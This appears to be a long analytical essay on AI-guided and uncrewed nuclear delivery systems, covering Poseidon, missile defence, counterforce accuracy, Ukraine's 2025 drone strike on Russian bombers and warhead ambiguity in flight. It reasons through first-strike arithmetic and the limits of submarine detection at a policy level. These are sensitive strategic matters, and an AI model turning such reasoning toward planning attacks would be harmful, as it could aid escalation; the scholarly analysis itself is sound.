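Even doubling a bomber's endurance would be useful. If a patrol area lies ten hours from base, a bomber that can fly for 40 hours spends 20 of them on patrol, and one that can fly for 80 hours spends 60. Covering the area for a 30-day month would take 36 flights with the shorter-range bomber and 12 with the longer-range one. But American bomber patrols in the 1960s already managed this by rotating crews, so longer flights would only make such patrols cheaper.

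A drone that refuels in flight can stay up for weeks only while its tankers and their airfields survive, and an enemy planning a first strike would surely attack those too. Once they are gone, the drone has only the fuel left in its tanks. This may be enough for prompt retaliation, but not for keeping the drone waiting for days while its owners work out what happened. A long patrol also gives an enemy more time to find and follow an aircraft than a one-day flight does.

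Crews limit the endurance of submarines less than one might expect. Press reports describe very long British patrols, though the Royal Navy does not publish their length, and such voyages are very hard on the people aboard. Horowitz thinks uncrewed submarines might stay out for years. He suggests that this could most help states with few nuclear platforms, because each submarine in port is a large part of their force. If a state has three submarines and each spends a quarter of its time at sea, it cannot keep even one out continuously. If uncrewed submarines spent three-quarters of their time at sea, it could always have two out. That would be a serious gain if a reactor and its connected systems can run for months with nobody aboard to repair them.

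### Cheap drones and alert defences

Horowitz and colleagues note that weaker nuclear states may see drones as a cheaper, longer-range alternative to bombers, but that cheap drones would probably survive less often than expensive ones. The war in Ukraine supports their view, since each side's defences appear to stop about nine in ten missiles and drones.

If each drone independently had a one in ten chance of getting through, a state would need to send 22 for a 90 per cent chance that at least one arrived. That might be good value with conventional explosives, but with nuclear weapons it could mean using 22 warheads to deliver two or three. A small nuclear power may have only a few dozen warheads, so saving money on the aircraft would make little sense.

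Serim notes that cheap drones without warheads could distract or disrupt the defences. A state could then put its few warheads on better delivery vehicles. Serim also expects adversaries to develop countermeasures and to compete in more complex nuclear weapons, so an early advantage might not last.

Slowness matters mainly because it gives the defenders time. The threat of retaliation can still deter if the attack would arrive a day later, but the state that struck first would expect retaliation and have its air defences largely intact. A propeller drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour would take 25 hours to cover 5,000 kilometres, and alerted fighters might be able to reach it for much of the flight.

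Drones have been more effective when they started close to their targets. In June 2025 Ukraine launched small drones from lorries parked near Russian airfields and destroyed or damaged several strategic bombers. Su and colleagues also mention AI-guided Ukrainian drones that damaged early-warning radars and aircraft. These attacks provide little evidence about whether a slow drone could cross a continent, but they make the fear behind the stabilising argument seem reasonable, because they show that bombers parked in the open are vulnerable even to an enemy without nuclear weapons.

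### What Poseidon adds

Poseidon avoids air defences and missile interceptors by travelling underwater. According to Nilsen, it reportedly has a range of 10,000 kilometres and can dive to 1,000 metres, which could make it hard for ordinary anti-submarine forces to stop. Nilsen describes it as a second-strike weapon, for use after the opening exchange of a nuclear war.

Until launch, Poseidon depends on its submarine surviving a first strike. The submarine Khabarovsk will join the Pacific Fleet, where Russia is building a special facility for the weapon, and the navy expects to send the second submarine to the Northern Fleet. If both were in port when an attack came, Russia could lose twelve Poseidons in two places. Poseidon therefore helps more with getting past defences than with surviving a first strike.

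Horowitz and colleagues judged that even if AI let the Poseidon torpedo evade pursuers, it would improve Russia's deterrent only marginally. A torpedo can threaten coasts and ships, but not missile silos or inland command centres and cities. If American defences and precision weapons could neutralise Russia's missiles, Poseidon alone could not reach most of the targets in Russian war plans.

This judgement depends on how much Russia needs to threaten. A state that wants to destroy an enemy's forces and command system needs to hit targets inland. If it only wants to deter an attack on itself, being able to destroy New York and Los Angeles might well be enough. Poseidon could then be a powerful deterrent by itself, and it adds little mainly because Russia already has hundreds of missiles that can destroy the same cities.

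Horowitz and colleagues allow that torpedoes might matter more where a larger share of an adversary's important targets lies on the coast, or where fallout from a coastal explosion would reach them. They do not name any countries, but geography suggests some:

- **North Korea and Japan.** Japan's largest cities are on the coast, and Japanese and American missile defences give North Korea a reason to want another route. Its Haeil drone could be more significant here than any torpedo aimed at the United States.
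- **Russia and Britain.** All of Britain's nuclear submarines operate from one base on the Scottish coast. A torpedo could threaten the base, though not a submarine already at sea, and Russia has many faster ways to do the same.
- **India and Pakistan.** Each has a great port city, Mumbai and Karachi, but both capitals are far inland. A torpedo would give either state a way past missile defences to part of what it wants to threaten.

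A weapon like Poseidon would be even less useful against Russia, because Moscow is hundreds of kilometres from the sea. The United States and its allies therefore have little reason to copy it, even if it works.

Poseidon also seems a poor weapon for limited nuclear use, in which a state fires one or a few weapons to scare its enemy into stopping a war. Horowitz and colleagues argue that a very large explosion on the American coast would invite retaliation in kind. A smaller warhead would reduce this problem only partly, because Americans would hardly see an attack on a port city as limited.

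Russia's Poseidon torpedo may matter more in a war at sea, where Russian leaders might be readier to use a nuclear weapon against a fleet. Fear of such an attack could make Western governments more cautious in a crisis, or it could lead them to promise to answer in kind, which would make a nuclear exchange more plausible. Both possibilities assume that the torpedo can find moving ships, which remains doubtful.

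### Missile defence and the replies to it

Russia says it is building Poseidon in response to American missile defence, but today's defence is small. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to defend against long-range missiles, mainly from North Korea. The New START treaty allowed Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. If only a tenth of those survived a first strike and every interceptor hit a different warhead, more than 100 would get through.

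The Russian worry makes more sense if the defences grow. A defence that can stop 40 missiles would barely affect an opening attack by 400, but it could stop the entire retaliation if a first strike had already reduced those 400 to 40. So a defence too weak to stop an opening attack may still be able to stop retaliation, and the other side has to plan for that.

The current American plan, Golden Dome, began with an executive order in January 2025 that called for defence against missile attacks by any adversary, including Russia and China. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the first stage is narrower. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September that this stage would combine existing systems by 2028 to defend against attacks by rogue states and surprise attacks on the national leadership. A second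 stage, with newer technology, would follow by 2035. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for space-based interceptors, and flight tests will begin in 2027.

The cost and funding are less certain. Guetlein has put the cost at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over twenty years for a system that met every requirement in the order. The Republican Senate majority leader indicated in September that Congress was unlikely to approve the next special instalment.

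The physicists Lamb and Grego argue in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (2026) that the scheme is unworkable. If they are right, Russian missiles will continue to get through, and Russia does not need Poseidon to get past the defence. But their companion article, *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (2026), argues that even an ineffective defence can be dangerous, because rivals plan for what it might be able to do in future, and a huge budget with an ambitious goal gives them reason to assume the worst. Brookings' *The right dome for America* (2026) likewise warns of an arms race without the promised protection.

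The timing partly supports the claim that Russia developed Poseidon in response to American missile defences. The United States announced its withdrawal from the treaty limiting missile defences in 2001, and Russia began building the submarine Khabarovsk in 2014. Golden Dome came far too late to have caused Poseidon, though it may help to keep the programme funded. Other motives, such as prestige or the interests of the shipyards, could also fit this sequence, and Putin's 2018 explanation was a convenient one for a Russian leader.

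Missile defence explains larger arsenals much better than it explains AI guidance. Lamb and Grego say the simplest answer to a defence is to put more warheads on existing missiles. Russia could do so quickly, and New START's limits lapsed in February 2026. China is enlarging its arsenal and has built many new silos. Su and colleagues describe Pakistan's work on a missile with several warheads as partly a reply to Indian defences. None of these measures requires a weapon that chooses its own route. A state with very few warheads might find AI guidance more attractive, because it cannot overwhelm a defence with numbers.

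Some defences would also put more pressure on decision-makers. An interceptor meant to hit a missile while its engines are still burning has only a few minutes to do so. Lamb and Grego warn that this would make crises faster, more automated and more prone to mistakes. A rival that had bought uncrewed weapons to feel safer could then face an opponent with less time to recognise an accident.

### Do insecure states take the most risks?

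Horowitz claims that doubt about being able to launch a second strike leads to dangerous uses of AI. This seems to weaken the argument that uncrewed weapons are stabilising, because the states with most to gain from them would also be the most willing to deploy them before they were safe. He names North Korea, and "even Pakistan", as states that might be more tempted, all else being equal.

Russia is Horowitz's main example, but it fits the claim imperfectly. It has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, with missiles in silos, on lorries and in submarines. Horowitz attributes its interest in uncrewed weapons to its perceived weakness in conventional forces, which could lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That concern is different from a fear that it could not retaliate at all.

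Horowitz recognises that distrust of soldiers could also explain an autocrat's interest in uncrewed weapons. Russia and North Korea are both autocracies, so their behaviour cannot show which explanation is right. Su and colleagues suggest another motive, fear of falling behind a rival in technology, which could affect even a state with a very secure deterrent.

Horowitz expects insecure states to be less willing to sign agreements that keep people in control of nuclear launches, and public commitments provide a weak early test of this. Russia and North Korea have taken no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons, as he would predict, but neither have India and Israel. Pakistan, which he considers one of the likelier risk-takers, joined the United States, Britain and France in endorsing an international document in 2024 that supports human control. The document is not binding, and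 it concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons more than how they are delivered.

Doubt can also lead to conservative choices. Su and colleagues describe a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, that raised concerns about new threats to missile submarines. The report proposed putting long-range missiles on mobile launchers, as the Soviet Union had done by the 1980s.

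A better test would measure a state's confidence in its nuclear forces before looking at what it had done with AI. Researchers could estimate that confidence from the share of its warheads likely to survive an attack and from what its officers write about their fears. They could then record whether the state had tested an uncrewed nuclear platform, how much control it kept after launch, and whether it accepted safety problems that other states had refused to. Because there are only nine nuclear-armed states and most are very secretive, tracking changes within one country over time would probably be more informative than ranking all nine.

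China may be the most useful case because it remains an autocracy while its arsenal grows and becomes harder to destroy. If Horowitz is right that states are more interested in risky uncrewed nuclear weapons when they lack confidence in their second strike, China's interest should decline as its second strike becomes more secure. If that interest grows instead, distrust of soldiers or rivalry with the United States would be a better explanation.

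## Accuracy and the temptation to strike first

A weapon that can navigate through jamming and recognise its target would help a state strike back after an attack. It could also help that state attack first, by finding the missile trucks, bombers and warships that a rival needs to retaliate. A government that buys such a weapon for its own security may therefore make its rival feel less safe.

How much the rival should worry depends largely on what the software can recognise. A drone that can identify only coastlines and cities is of little use for a first strike, but one that can tell a mobile missile launcher from a fuel lorry could be very useful. The two drones may differ only in their training images, which satellites cannot photograph. The owner could promise that the weapon doesn't target launchers, but the rival would have little reason to believe it.

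Speed and position matter too. A Poseidon torpedo takes many hours to arrive and cannot reach a missile silo, so it is a poor weapon for a disarming attack. A nuclear-armed drone circling a few minutes' flight from a missile base would be much more alarming, even if its owner had sent it up only to protect it from attack.

### Why nuclear forces may be easier to destroy

States protect their nuclear weapons by putting them in hardened silos, moving and hiding them, and having many of them. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press make the best-known argument that all three protections are weakening. They argue that more accurate weapons threaten the silos, better sensors threaten the hidden forces, and cuts to arsenals since the Cold War have left attackers with fewer targets.

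*Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, an article summary published by the Belfer Center, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. If each warhead succeeds or fails independently, an attacker in 1985 would have needed 25 warheads per silo to reach 90 per cent. At the 2017 rate, firing one warhead at each of 200 silos would leave about 20 missiles, and firing two at each would leave about two.

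Little of this depends on AI guidance. Lieber and Press attribute the gain in accuracy to better missile guidance and to more exact measurement of a submarine's own position. A silo doesn't move, so a ballistic missile on a fixed course can hit it. AI guidance would matter more against moving targets, where the evidence is weaker.

In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press point out that radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and data processing have improved since then. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the American think tank FPRI, describes a growing ability to attack nuclear forces "even though they are mobile". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that future AI might locate missiles and submarines well enough to make a preventive strike look much less risky.

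In 2006 Lieber and Press also modelled a complete attack, using the methods Cold War analysts had used to show that neither superpower could disarm the other. This time the results suggested that an American first strike could destroy even Russia's arsenal, as they recall in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016).

Horowitz and colleagues object that the argument assumes the attacker's sensors and data all remain available and the enemy does nothing to interfere with them. Those conditions fit a surprise attack in peacetime better than a nuclear war that grows out of a conventional one. By the time a conventional war turned nuclear, the enemy would probably have dispersed its launchers and put out decoys.

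### Fifty launchers

Horowitz and colleagues also argue that an attacker must find, track and hit nearly every launcher at about the same time, because one surviving warhead can destroy a city.

Suppose a state has 50 launchers and an attacker destroys each one with probability 0.95, independently of the others. On average, 2.5 launchers survive. The chance of destroying all 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent.

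| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.8% | 0.1 | 90% |

Firing a second weapon at each launcher helps only if the attacker knows where the launcher is. Suppose the 95 per cent combines a 97 per cent chance of locating a launcher with a 98 per cent chance of hitting it once located. A second shot at each located launcher makes a hit almost certain, but the chance that no launcher survives rises only to about 21 per cent, because the attacker may not have found them all. No number of further shots can raise that chance above 22 per cent.

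The assumption of independence also matters. If the weapons' successes and failures were instead fully correlated, an attack might have a 95 per cent chance of destroying all 50 launchers and a 5 per cent chance of destroying none. The average number of survivors would still be 2.5, but the attacker would disarm its enemy 19 times in 20. Weapons that share the same software would move an attack some way towards this extreme, making both complete success and complete failure more likely.

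A 5 per cent chance of losing 50 cities would probably deter a leader considering a surprise attack outside a crisis. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from NIDS, a Japanese defence research institute, describes the optimists' view that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because an attacker cannot dismiss a small chance of retaliation.

This reasoning is less reassuring in a crisis. Suppose a leader fears that the other side is about to fire all 50 of its launchers, each with one warhead. If the leader waits, the expected number of warheads that land is 50 times the probability of attack. If the leader strikes first and destroys 95 per cent of the launchers, about 2.5 warheads will land. On this crude count, striking first looks better once the probability of attack exceeds 5 per cent. If the first strike could destroy only half the launchers,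 the probability would have to exceed 50 per cent.

Real leaders would also consider that a first strike makes war certain and kills a great many people on the other side. But the calculation shows why accuracy can be dangerous long before it allows a perfect disarming strike, because a leader who expects to be attacked anyway has a reason to destroy as many launchers as possible, even if some will survive.

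### Finding trucks and submarines

Lieber and Press's analysis of tracking mobile launchers relies on satellites that pass over the roads about every 24 minutes, and on drones and other aircraft monitoring from a distance. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour can cover 16 kilometres between passes. It could then be anywhere in a circle of about 800 square kilometres, though roads and terrain would rule out much of that area.

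Horowitz stresses that an attacker needs more than a truck's location at a given moment. The attacker has to pass that location to a weapon, and the truck may have moved by the time the weapon arrives. The attacker must also do this for every truck, possibly across a very large country.

A weapon that could search an area and recognise the truck by itself would solve part of this problem, and this is probably where AI guidance would add most to a first strike. The Swedish drone that picked out an armoured vehicle in January 2026 did something similar, but on a test range. A drone hunting missile trucks would also have to survive air defences and avoid attacking decoys.

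Submarines are harder to find. An attacker has to detect something underwater, establish that it is a missile submarine, follow it and bring a weapon within range, which according to Horowitz and colleagues can take hours or days. Some analysts expect large numbers of cheap drones to make this much easier. Horowitz and colleagues think that they exaggerate, mostly because of physical limits:

- **Range.** Small drones carry small sensors, which detect a submarine only at short distances.
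- **Endurance.** Batteries run down. Gliders that draw energy from differences in water temperature last much longer but are too slow to follow a submarine.
- **Communication.** Messages travel slowly and not very far underwater. Relays on the surface or in the air could help, but the enemy can jam them.

If each drone could detect a submarine within 10 kilometres, covering a million square kilometres of open ocean would take about 3,200 drones at once. A line across a strait 1,000 kilometres wide would take 50. Halving the detection range would double the number needed for the strait and quadruple the number for the ocean.

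Narrow passages are much easier to watch, but Horowitz and colleagues note that only British and Chinese missile submarines must pass through them to reach their main targets. China can also reach those targets with land-based mobile missiles. A British admiral they cite thought that even the passages on either side of Ireland would need a great many sensors, which the submarine's protectors could destroy or deceive.

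History gives Lieber and Press some support. They write that during parts of the Cold War the United States followed every Soviet missile submarine at sea, without modern AI. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas reply in *New Era or New Error?* (2019), an exchange with Lieber and Press, that the two give no technically valid basis for thinking American submarines are becoming vulnerable. Both points can be right, because Soviet submarines were for many years much noisier than American ones, so success in tracking them is weak evidence that American submarines can be tracked.

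AI has improved a lot since this exchange, which weakens any objection that computers could not sort through the data quickly enough. The US Navy's Task Force Ocean has already tried to train software to track submarines better than people do. The physical objections have weakened less, and Horowitz still argued in 2026 that watching submarines on this scale would require advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as in AI.

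### Fear of being disarmed

A state that overestimates the threat can still act dangerously. Horowitz and colleagues warn that leaders who believe automation has undermined their deterrent, or soon will, may put their weapons on higher alert or let officers launch them without orders from the capital. Either step would make an accident or a misjudgement more likely. *Against racing to AGI* adds that frightened nuclear powers would have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously.

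The two sides may also draw opposite conclusions from the same estimate. An attacker with an 8 per cent chance of complete success should probably not strike. But the other side's leaders would expect to keep only two or three of their 50 launchers after an attack, and in a severe crisis they might prefer to use all 50 before they were attacked. Confidence in a second strike is valuable partly because it removes this pressure.

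Lieber and Press draw a different lesson for the United States, which they think should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid further cuts to its arsenal. They think the ability to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons could discourage the enemy from starting or escalating a war, and would limit the damage if deterrence failed. They concede that it could also provoke arms races and lead rivals to deploy their weapons in dangerous ways. The concession is substantial because a rival on high alert could mistakenly do the United States more harm than it would ever have chosen to do.

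### Smaller warheads and limited strikes

Greater precision would let a state use fewer warheads in a limited nuclear strike, in which it fires one or a few weapons without trying to disarm its enemy. If each weapon has an even chance of hitting, the state needs five for a better than 95 per cent chance of destroying one target. A single weapon that hits 95 per cent of the time can do almost as well.

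More accurate weapons could also carry smaller warheads. The distance at which an explosion destroys a target grows with the cube root of its power, so a weapon that lands half as far from its target needs about an eighth of the power. Lieber and Press argue that accurate delivery allows nuclear attacks on military targets with almost no radioactive fallout, and so with far fewer deaths.

Precise guidance might remove the need for a nuclear warhead, though Lieber and Press doubt this for attacks on nuclear forces. The most powerful American conventional bombs explode with the force of three to five tons of TNT, and the weakest American nuclear weapon with about 300 tons, which gives it roughly four times the destructive radius. The larger radius helps when jamming or bad weather makes the weapon less accurate, or when a truck carrying a missile has moved since it was last seen. It would matter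 less if software could recognise the truck. AI guidance could therefore make a first strike more practical while reducing the need to use nuclear weapons in it.

Smaller and more accurate nuclear weapons might make leaders readier to use them. Lieber and Press think some leaders already have strong reasons to. A ruler who is losing a conventional war against the United States may expect prison or death, and may see a few nuclear explosions as the best chance of forcing a stalemate. From the mid-1960s until the end of the Cold War, NATO thought the Soviet bloc had overwhelming conventional forces and planned to escalate in much the same way. Lieber and Press want the United States to have accurate weapons of adjustable explosive power so that it can deter such a ruler, or respond without killing on a vast scale.

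A state that wants to frighten its enemy doesn't need much precision. Schelling advised Kennedy in 1961 that nuclear use should aim to raise the level of risk, which even an explosion over empty land could do. Precision matters more to leaders who want to destroy a particular target and who trust the enemy to notice their restraint. The enemy might well care more that they had used a nuclear weapon at all. A low yield could therefore make leaders more willing to use a weapon without doing much to limit the enemy's response.

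Mistakes would also matter more in a limited strike. Horowitz and colleagues warn that a weapon that selects its own target might hit the wrong one, or even strike a third country. One stray warhead among 500 would hardly change the course of an all-out nuclear war, but if a state fired only one and it hit a city instead of an airfield, nobody would treat the attack as limited.

Leaders may find nuclear use at sea the easiest to contemplate, because an explosion far from land would destroy no city and kill few civilians. Ships are also the targets against which AI guidance would help most. A warship moving at 30 knots can be 28 kilometres from its last reported position after half an hour, so a weapon that could recognise the ship would need far fewer position updates from outside.

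Horowitz and colleagues leave open whether a Russian threat to use nuclear weapons at sea, for instance with Poseidon, would lead to more caution or more escalation. Escalation is a concern partly because an American aircraft carrier has some 5,000 people aboard. Russia also has far fewer large warships than the United States, so an American president who had promised to respond in kind might find no equivalent target at sea and choose one on land.

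### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

The best recent evidence about attacks on nuclear forces is Ukraine's lorry-launched drone attack of 1 June 2025, which targeted airfields in five Russian regions. Ukraine used 117 drones, each reportedly costing a few thousand dollars at most (Wan, 2026, *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*). Ukraine had an ordinary military reason to attack the bombers at these airfields, which had been firing cruise missiles at it, but many of them can also carry nuclear weapons.

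Ukraine's security service claimed to have destroyed or damaged 41 aircraft. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *NATO says Ukrainian drone operation destroyed 10 to 13 Russian planes* (2025), NATO estimated that the attack destroyed 10 to 13 aircraft and damaged another 40, while Russia admitted only that several had caught fire. Analysts who studied satellite images and drone footage counted roughly as many destroyed aircraft as NATO did, but far fewer damaged ones. These analysts include Janes, the Warsaw research centre OSW in *Ukraine deals blow to Russian strategic aviation* (2025), and the open-source investigators cited in The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb*.

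| Source | Aircraft destroyed | Other losses |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's security service | 41 destroyed or damaged | Not given separately |
| NATO | 10–13 | Another 40 damaged |
| Janes | 12, of which 11 were bombers | 2 damaged, 8 possibly damaged |
| OSW | 12 bombers and a transport aircraft, destroyed or damaged | Not given separately |
| The Insider | 15 confirmed by satellite | Up to 23 aircraft hit, judging by drone footage |

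The wreckage at Belaya, a base in Siberia, is especially well documented. TWZ's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault* identifies seven destroyed bombers there from satellite photographs.

AI's role in the attack is less certain. OSW describes the drones as having AI-based guidance and taking off autonomously, and Wan writes that Ukraine had trained them with AI. Janes calls them FPV drones, which a pilot steers using video from the drone's camera. Ukraine's security service said that people flew the drones, and that when some lost their signal, software took over and followed a planned route. Nobody appears to have published how many aircraft the drones hit under software control, without a pilot. The attack is therefore better evidence for the value of launching close to a target than for AI guidance.

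Cheap drones destroyed part of Russia's nuclear force, but disarming the country would have been a far larger task. The confirmed wrecks were at only two airfields, Belaya and Olenya, and OSW estimates that Russia's long-range aviation lost nearly 10 per cent of its striking power. Russia still had its missiles in silos, on trucks and in submarines. Parked bombers are also much easier to hit than a missile truck hidden in a forest.

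Some Russian experts suggested a nuclear response and some military bloggers demanded one, but Wan found no similar calls among officials. The Russian government still had to judge whether Ukraine had meant to weaken Russia's nuclear forces and whether Western governments had helped. Ukraine reportedly had not told the United States about the attack beforehand. If Russia had blamed the United States anyway, Ukraine could have unintentionally set off a confrontation between two nuclear powers. Russia's restraint is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the attack left most of Russia's nuclear forces intact.

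In SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), Chernavskikh and Palayer argue that autonomy in conventional weapons can threaten a state's ability to retaliate even if no nuclear weapon uses AI. Horowitz and colleagues expect governments to accept more autonomy in conventional weapons than in nuclear ones, so this danger may well arrive first. Chernavskikh and Palayer connect Ukraine's drone attacks with Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine, which lists drones among the air attacks that might lead Russia to use nuclear weapons. A state under such an attack might also mistake it for the start of a nuclear one.

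India and Pakistan ran a similar risk in May 2025. ThePrint quotes Matt Korda, a SIPRI researcher, as saying that strikes on nuclear-related military sites, together with disinformation from third parties, "risked turning a conventional conflict into a nuclear crisis". Wan writes that television channels on both sides broadcast AI-generated reports of successful strikes on strategic targets. If leaders had believed such a report, they might have wrongly thought they were losing their nuclear weapons.

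Chernavskikh and Palayer expect large and varied arsenals to remain fairly secure in the near term, because an attacker would still need a great many weapons to destroy submarines, silos and scattered airfields. They are more worried about smaller forces, which are easier to destroy completely. If the attacker in the earlier example faced 10 launchers instead of 50, its chance of destroying them all would rise from 8 to 60 per cent. They think fear of advanced American conventional weapons is probably one reason China is enlarging its arsenal. Their examples of smaller forces are India, North Korea and Pakistan. Horowitz suspects that North Korea and Pakistan might also take more risks with AI in their own nuclear weapons.

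## Telling nuclear weapons from conventional ones in flight

A state that fears a disarming strike will want to know what an approaching missile is carrying. Radar can show the missile's speed, height and course, and perhaps its type, but not whether the warhead is nuclear.

A country that detects a weapon in flight may not know what warhead it carries (payload ambiguity), where it will come down (destination ambiguity) or what its owner is trying to do (intent ambiguity). Pakistan faced all three in March 2022, when an Indian BrahMos cruise missile came down more than 100 kilometres inside its territory. India said it had fired the missile by accident. Pakistan's military reported that the missile had started on a course within India and then suddenly turned. It had no live warhead, and Pakistan did not retaliate.

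In *Is It a Nuke?*, Acton (2020) calls mistaking a conventional weapon for a nuclear one a false positive, and the opposite mistake a false negative. Most of the debate has been about false positives after launch, but the only probable mistake in flight he identifies is a false negative. In August 1945, the Japanese presumably took the bomber approaching Hiroshima for an ordinary one.

### Dual-capable weapons before AI

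That bomber, the B-29, was already dual-capable. American planners had designed it for conventional bombs, and its later reputation as an atomic bomber caused confusion. When the United States sent B-29s to Europe during the Berlin blockade of 1948, it described them in press releases as "atomic-capable", although it had not modified those aircraft to carry an atomic bomb. Today every American and Russian aircraft with a nuclear role also has a conventional one.

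Missiles also came to carry both nuclear and conventional warheads as they became accurate enough to be useful with ordinary explosives. China's DF-26 has a range of about 4,000 kilometres, and according to CSIS its crews can quickly swap nuclear and conventional payloads in the field. In *China's DF-26*, Pollack finds evidence in Chinese sources that every launcher, and perhaps every missile, can take any of the available warheads. He also reports a competing interpretation, in which the army permanently assigns each launcher to either a nuclear or a conventional brigade.

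If nuclear and conventional brigades are separate, an American analyst watching a launch could largely tell what the missile carries by knowing which brigade fired it. That knowledge would help much less if crews swap warheads in the field. The US Defense Intelligence Agency takes the possibility of swapping seriously, and warned in a report quoted by The Washington Times that "commingling" nuclear and conventional capabilities could lead to inadvertent escalation.

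Russia has separate conventional and nuclear versions of the same cruise missile, the Kh-101 and the Kh-102 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, 2026). Outsiders can seldom observe air-launched cruise missiles before bombers release them, so most of the doubt about which version a missile is arises in flight.

Under President George W. Bush, the Pentagon wanted to replace the nuclear warheads on some Trident submarine missiles with conventional ones. Congress declined to fund the plan, partly because another country might have mistaken a conventional Trident for a nuclear one after launch. This concern was unrelated to AI, since Trident missiles follow a preset course.

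### What AI guidance would add

Where a ballistic missile is heading is usually the easiest of the three questions to answer. Once its engines stop, physics largely determines where an ordinary warhead will land. Chernavskikh and Palayer of SIPRI say AI is good at this kind of prediction but bad at inferring an adversary's intentions.

A missile's destination is also a clue to its payload. A single missile heading for an ammunition depot near the front is probably conventional, while one heading for a field of missile silos is more worrying. The destination of a cruise missile is already hard to predict because planners can program turns into its route. It would be even harder to predict if the missile chose its own turns, and its owner could no longer reassure anyone by announcing the route in advance. No nuclear weapon in service is known to choose its own route, but a defender might soon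 suspect that one could.

Loitering would make it harder for a defender to judge intent. Acton defines launch as the moment a weapon sets off towards its target after somebody has decided to use it. A ballistic missile launches when it leaves the launcher, but an aircraft or a loitering drone may not launch in this sense until long after take-off, when the order to attack arrives. A defender can see the drone take off but cannot see the decision to attack, which may come days later or never.

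Analysts have long had difficulty judging why a state puts nuclear forces on the ground on higher alert. During the Soviet Union's border clashes with China in March 1969, Soviet leaders raised the alert level of their missile forces in the Far East for several days. Perkovich (2026) writes that a state might do this to prepare an attack, to show the adversary how serious the situation is, or to help the forces survive. A state could launch a nuclear-armed drone for any of the same reasons.

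It is hard to say whether the extra time would calm the defender. Acton argues that mistakes before launch are probably more dangerous than mistakes after it. A leader with a missile minutes away can do little except wait or fire, and firing is so extreme that most leaders would probably wait. If the doubt lasts for days, the leader has milder options, such as raising alert levels or attacking a base, and is more likely to use them. A loitering weapon would give the leader more time and these milder options even after launch. But the defender could also use the time to call the weapon's owner or send a fighter to look at it.

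Loitering would also spread the problem to more countries. According to Acton, only the United States and Russia could launch on warning in 2020. Kristensen and Korda (2026) report in *World nuclear forces* that China's early-warning system was still under development. But a state without early-warning satellites can still use ordinary air-defence radar to watch an aircraft circling off its coast for hours, and could make a disastrous mistake about whether it is carrying a nuclear weapon.

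A defender may be unable to tell which drone in a group, if any, carries a nuclear warhead. Suppose 100 similar drones approach and there is a 1 per cent chance that one of them does. The chance for any particular drone is one in ten thousand, but the defender has to stop all 100 to be safe. If each drone had an independent 1 per cent chance of carrying a warhead, the chance of at least one in the group would be 63 per cent. That figure is probably misleading, because a government would make a single decision about whether to use nuclear weapons rather than a separate one for each drone.

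### How much a flight path can reveal

Suppose that 1 per cent of the launches a defender might see are nuclear. Suppose also that 90 per cent of nuclear weapons and 18 per cent of conventional ones take a certain kind of path, perhaps towards the capital. A nuclear weapon is then five times as likely as a conventional one to take that path.

Out of 10,000 launches, 100 would be nuclear, and 90 of those would take the path. Of the 9,900 conventional weapons, 1,782 would take it too. Seeing a weapon on this path would therefore raise the probability that it is nuclear from 1 per cent to about 5 per cent (90 out of 1,872), but it would still very likely be conventional.

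If AI guidance let both kinds of weapon change course freely, an observer would learn little from the path, and the estimate would stay near 1 per cent. That might be welcome in a quiet year, since fewer harmless launches would look alarming, but it is much less welcome in a crisis. The table repeats the calculation for a crisis in which the defender thinks 20 per cent of launches would be nuclear.

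| Nuclear share of launches | After seeing the suspicious path | After seeing another path | If paths carry no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 20% | 56% | 3% | 20% |

In the crisis, a defender who saw an innocent-looking path could lower the estimated chance that the weapon was nuclear from 20 per cent to 3. If AI guidance let the weapon change its route freely, nothing it did in flight would lower the estimate, although the guidance would not raise the estimate in this example either. All of these figures are invented, and the 1 per cent is the least reliable because nobody has a record of nuclear launches from which to estimate it.

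### Preparing for the worst

Even a low probability that an incoming missile is nuclear may justify preparation. A 1 per cent chance is enough if failing to prepare for a nuclear attack would do more than 99 times as much harm as preparing for one that never came. At 5 per cent, the ratio falls to about 20. Sending leaders to shelters, or missile trucks out of their garrisons, could easily meet this condition. Firing a nuclear weapon in reply is different, because a defender who did so in error would start a nuclear war.

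Preparations can look like threats. In the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, the United States wrongly believed that Soviet nuclear warheads were on their way to Egypt. Acton writes that this belief helped cause an American nuclear alert, which may have prompted a Soviet one.

Leaders also tend to assume the worst when analysts cannot give them an answer. During the Cuban missile crisis, American leaders assumed, with little direct evidence, that two types of Soviet aircraft in Cuba were nuclear-armed. Intelligence agencies can make the opposite mistake. In the same crisis, the CIA took all the Soviet coastal cruise missiles in Cuba to be conventional, and American officers planned an invasion without knowing that some had nuclear warheads.

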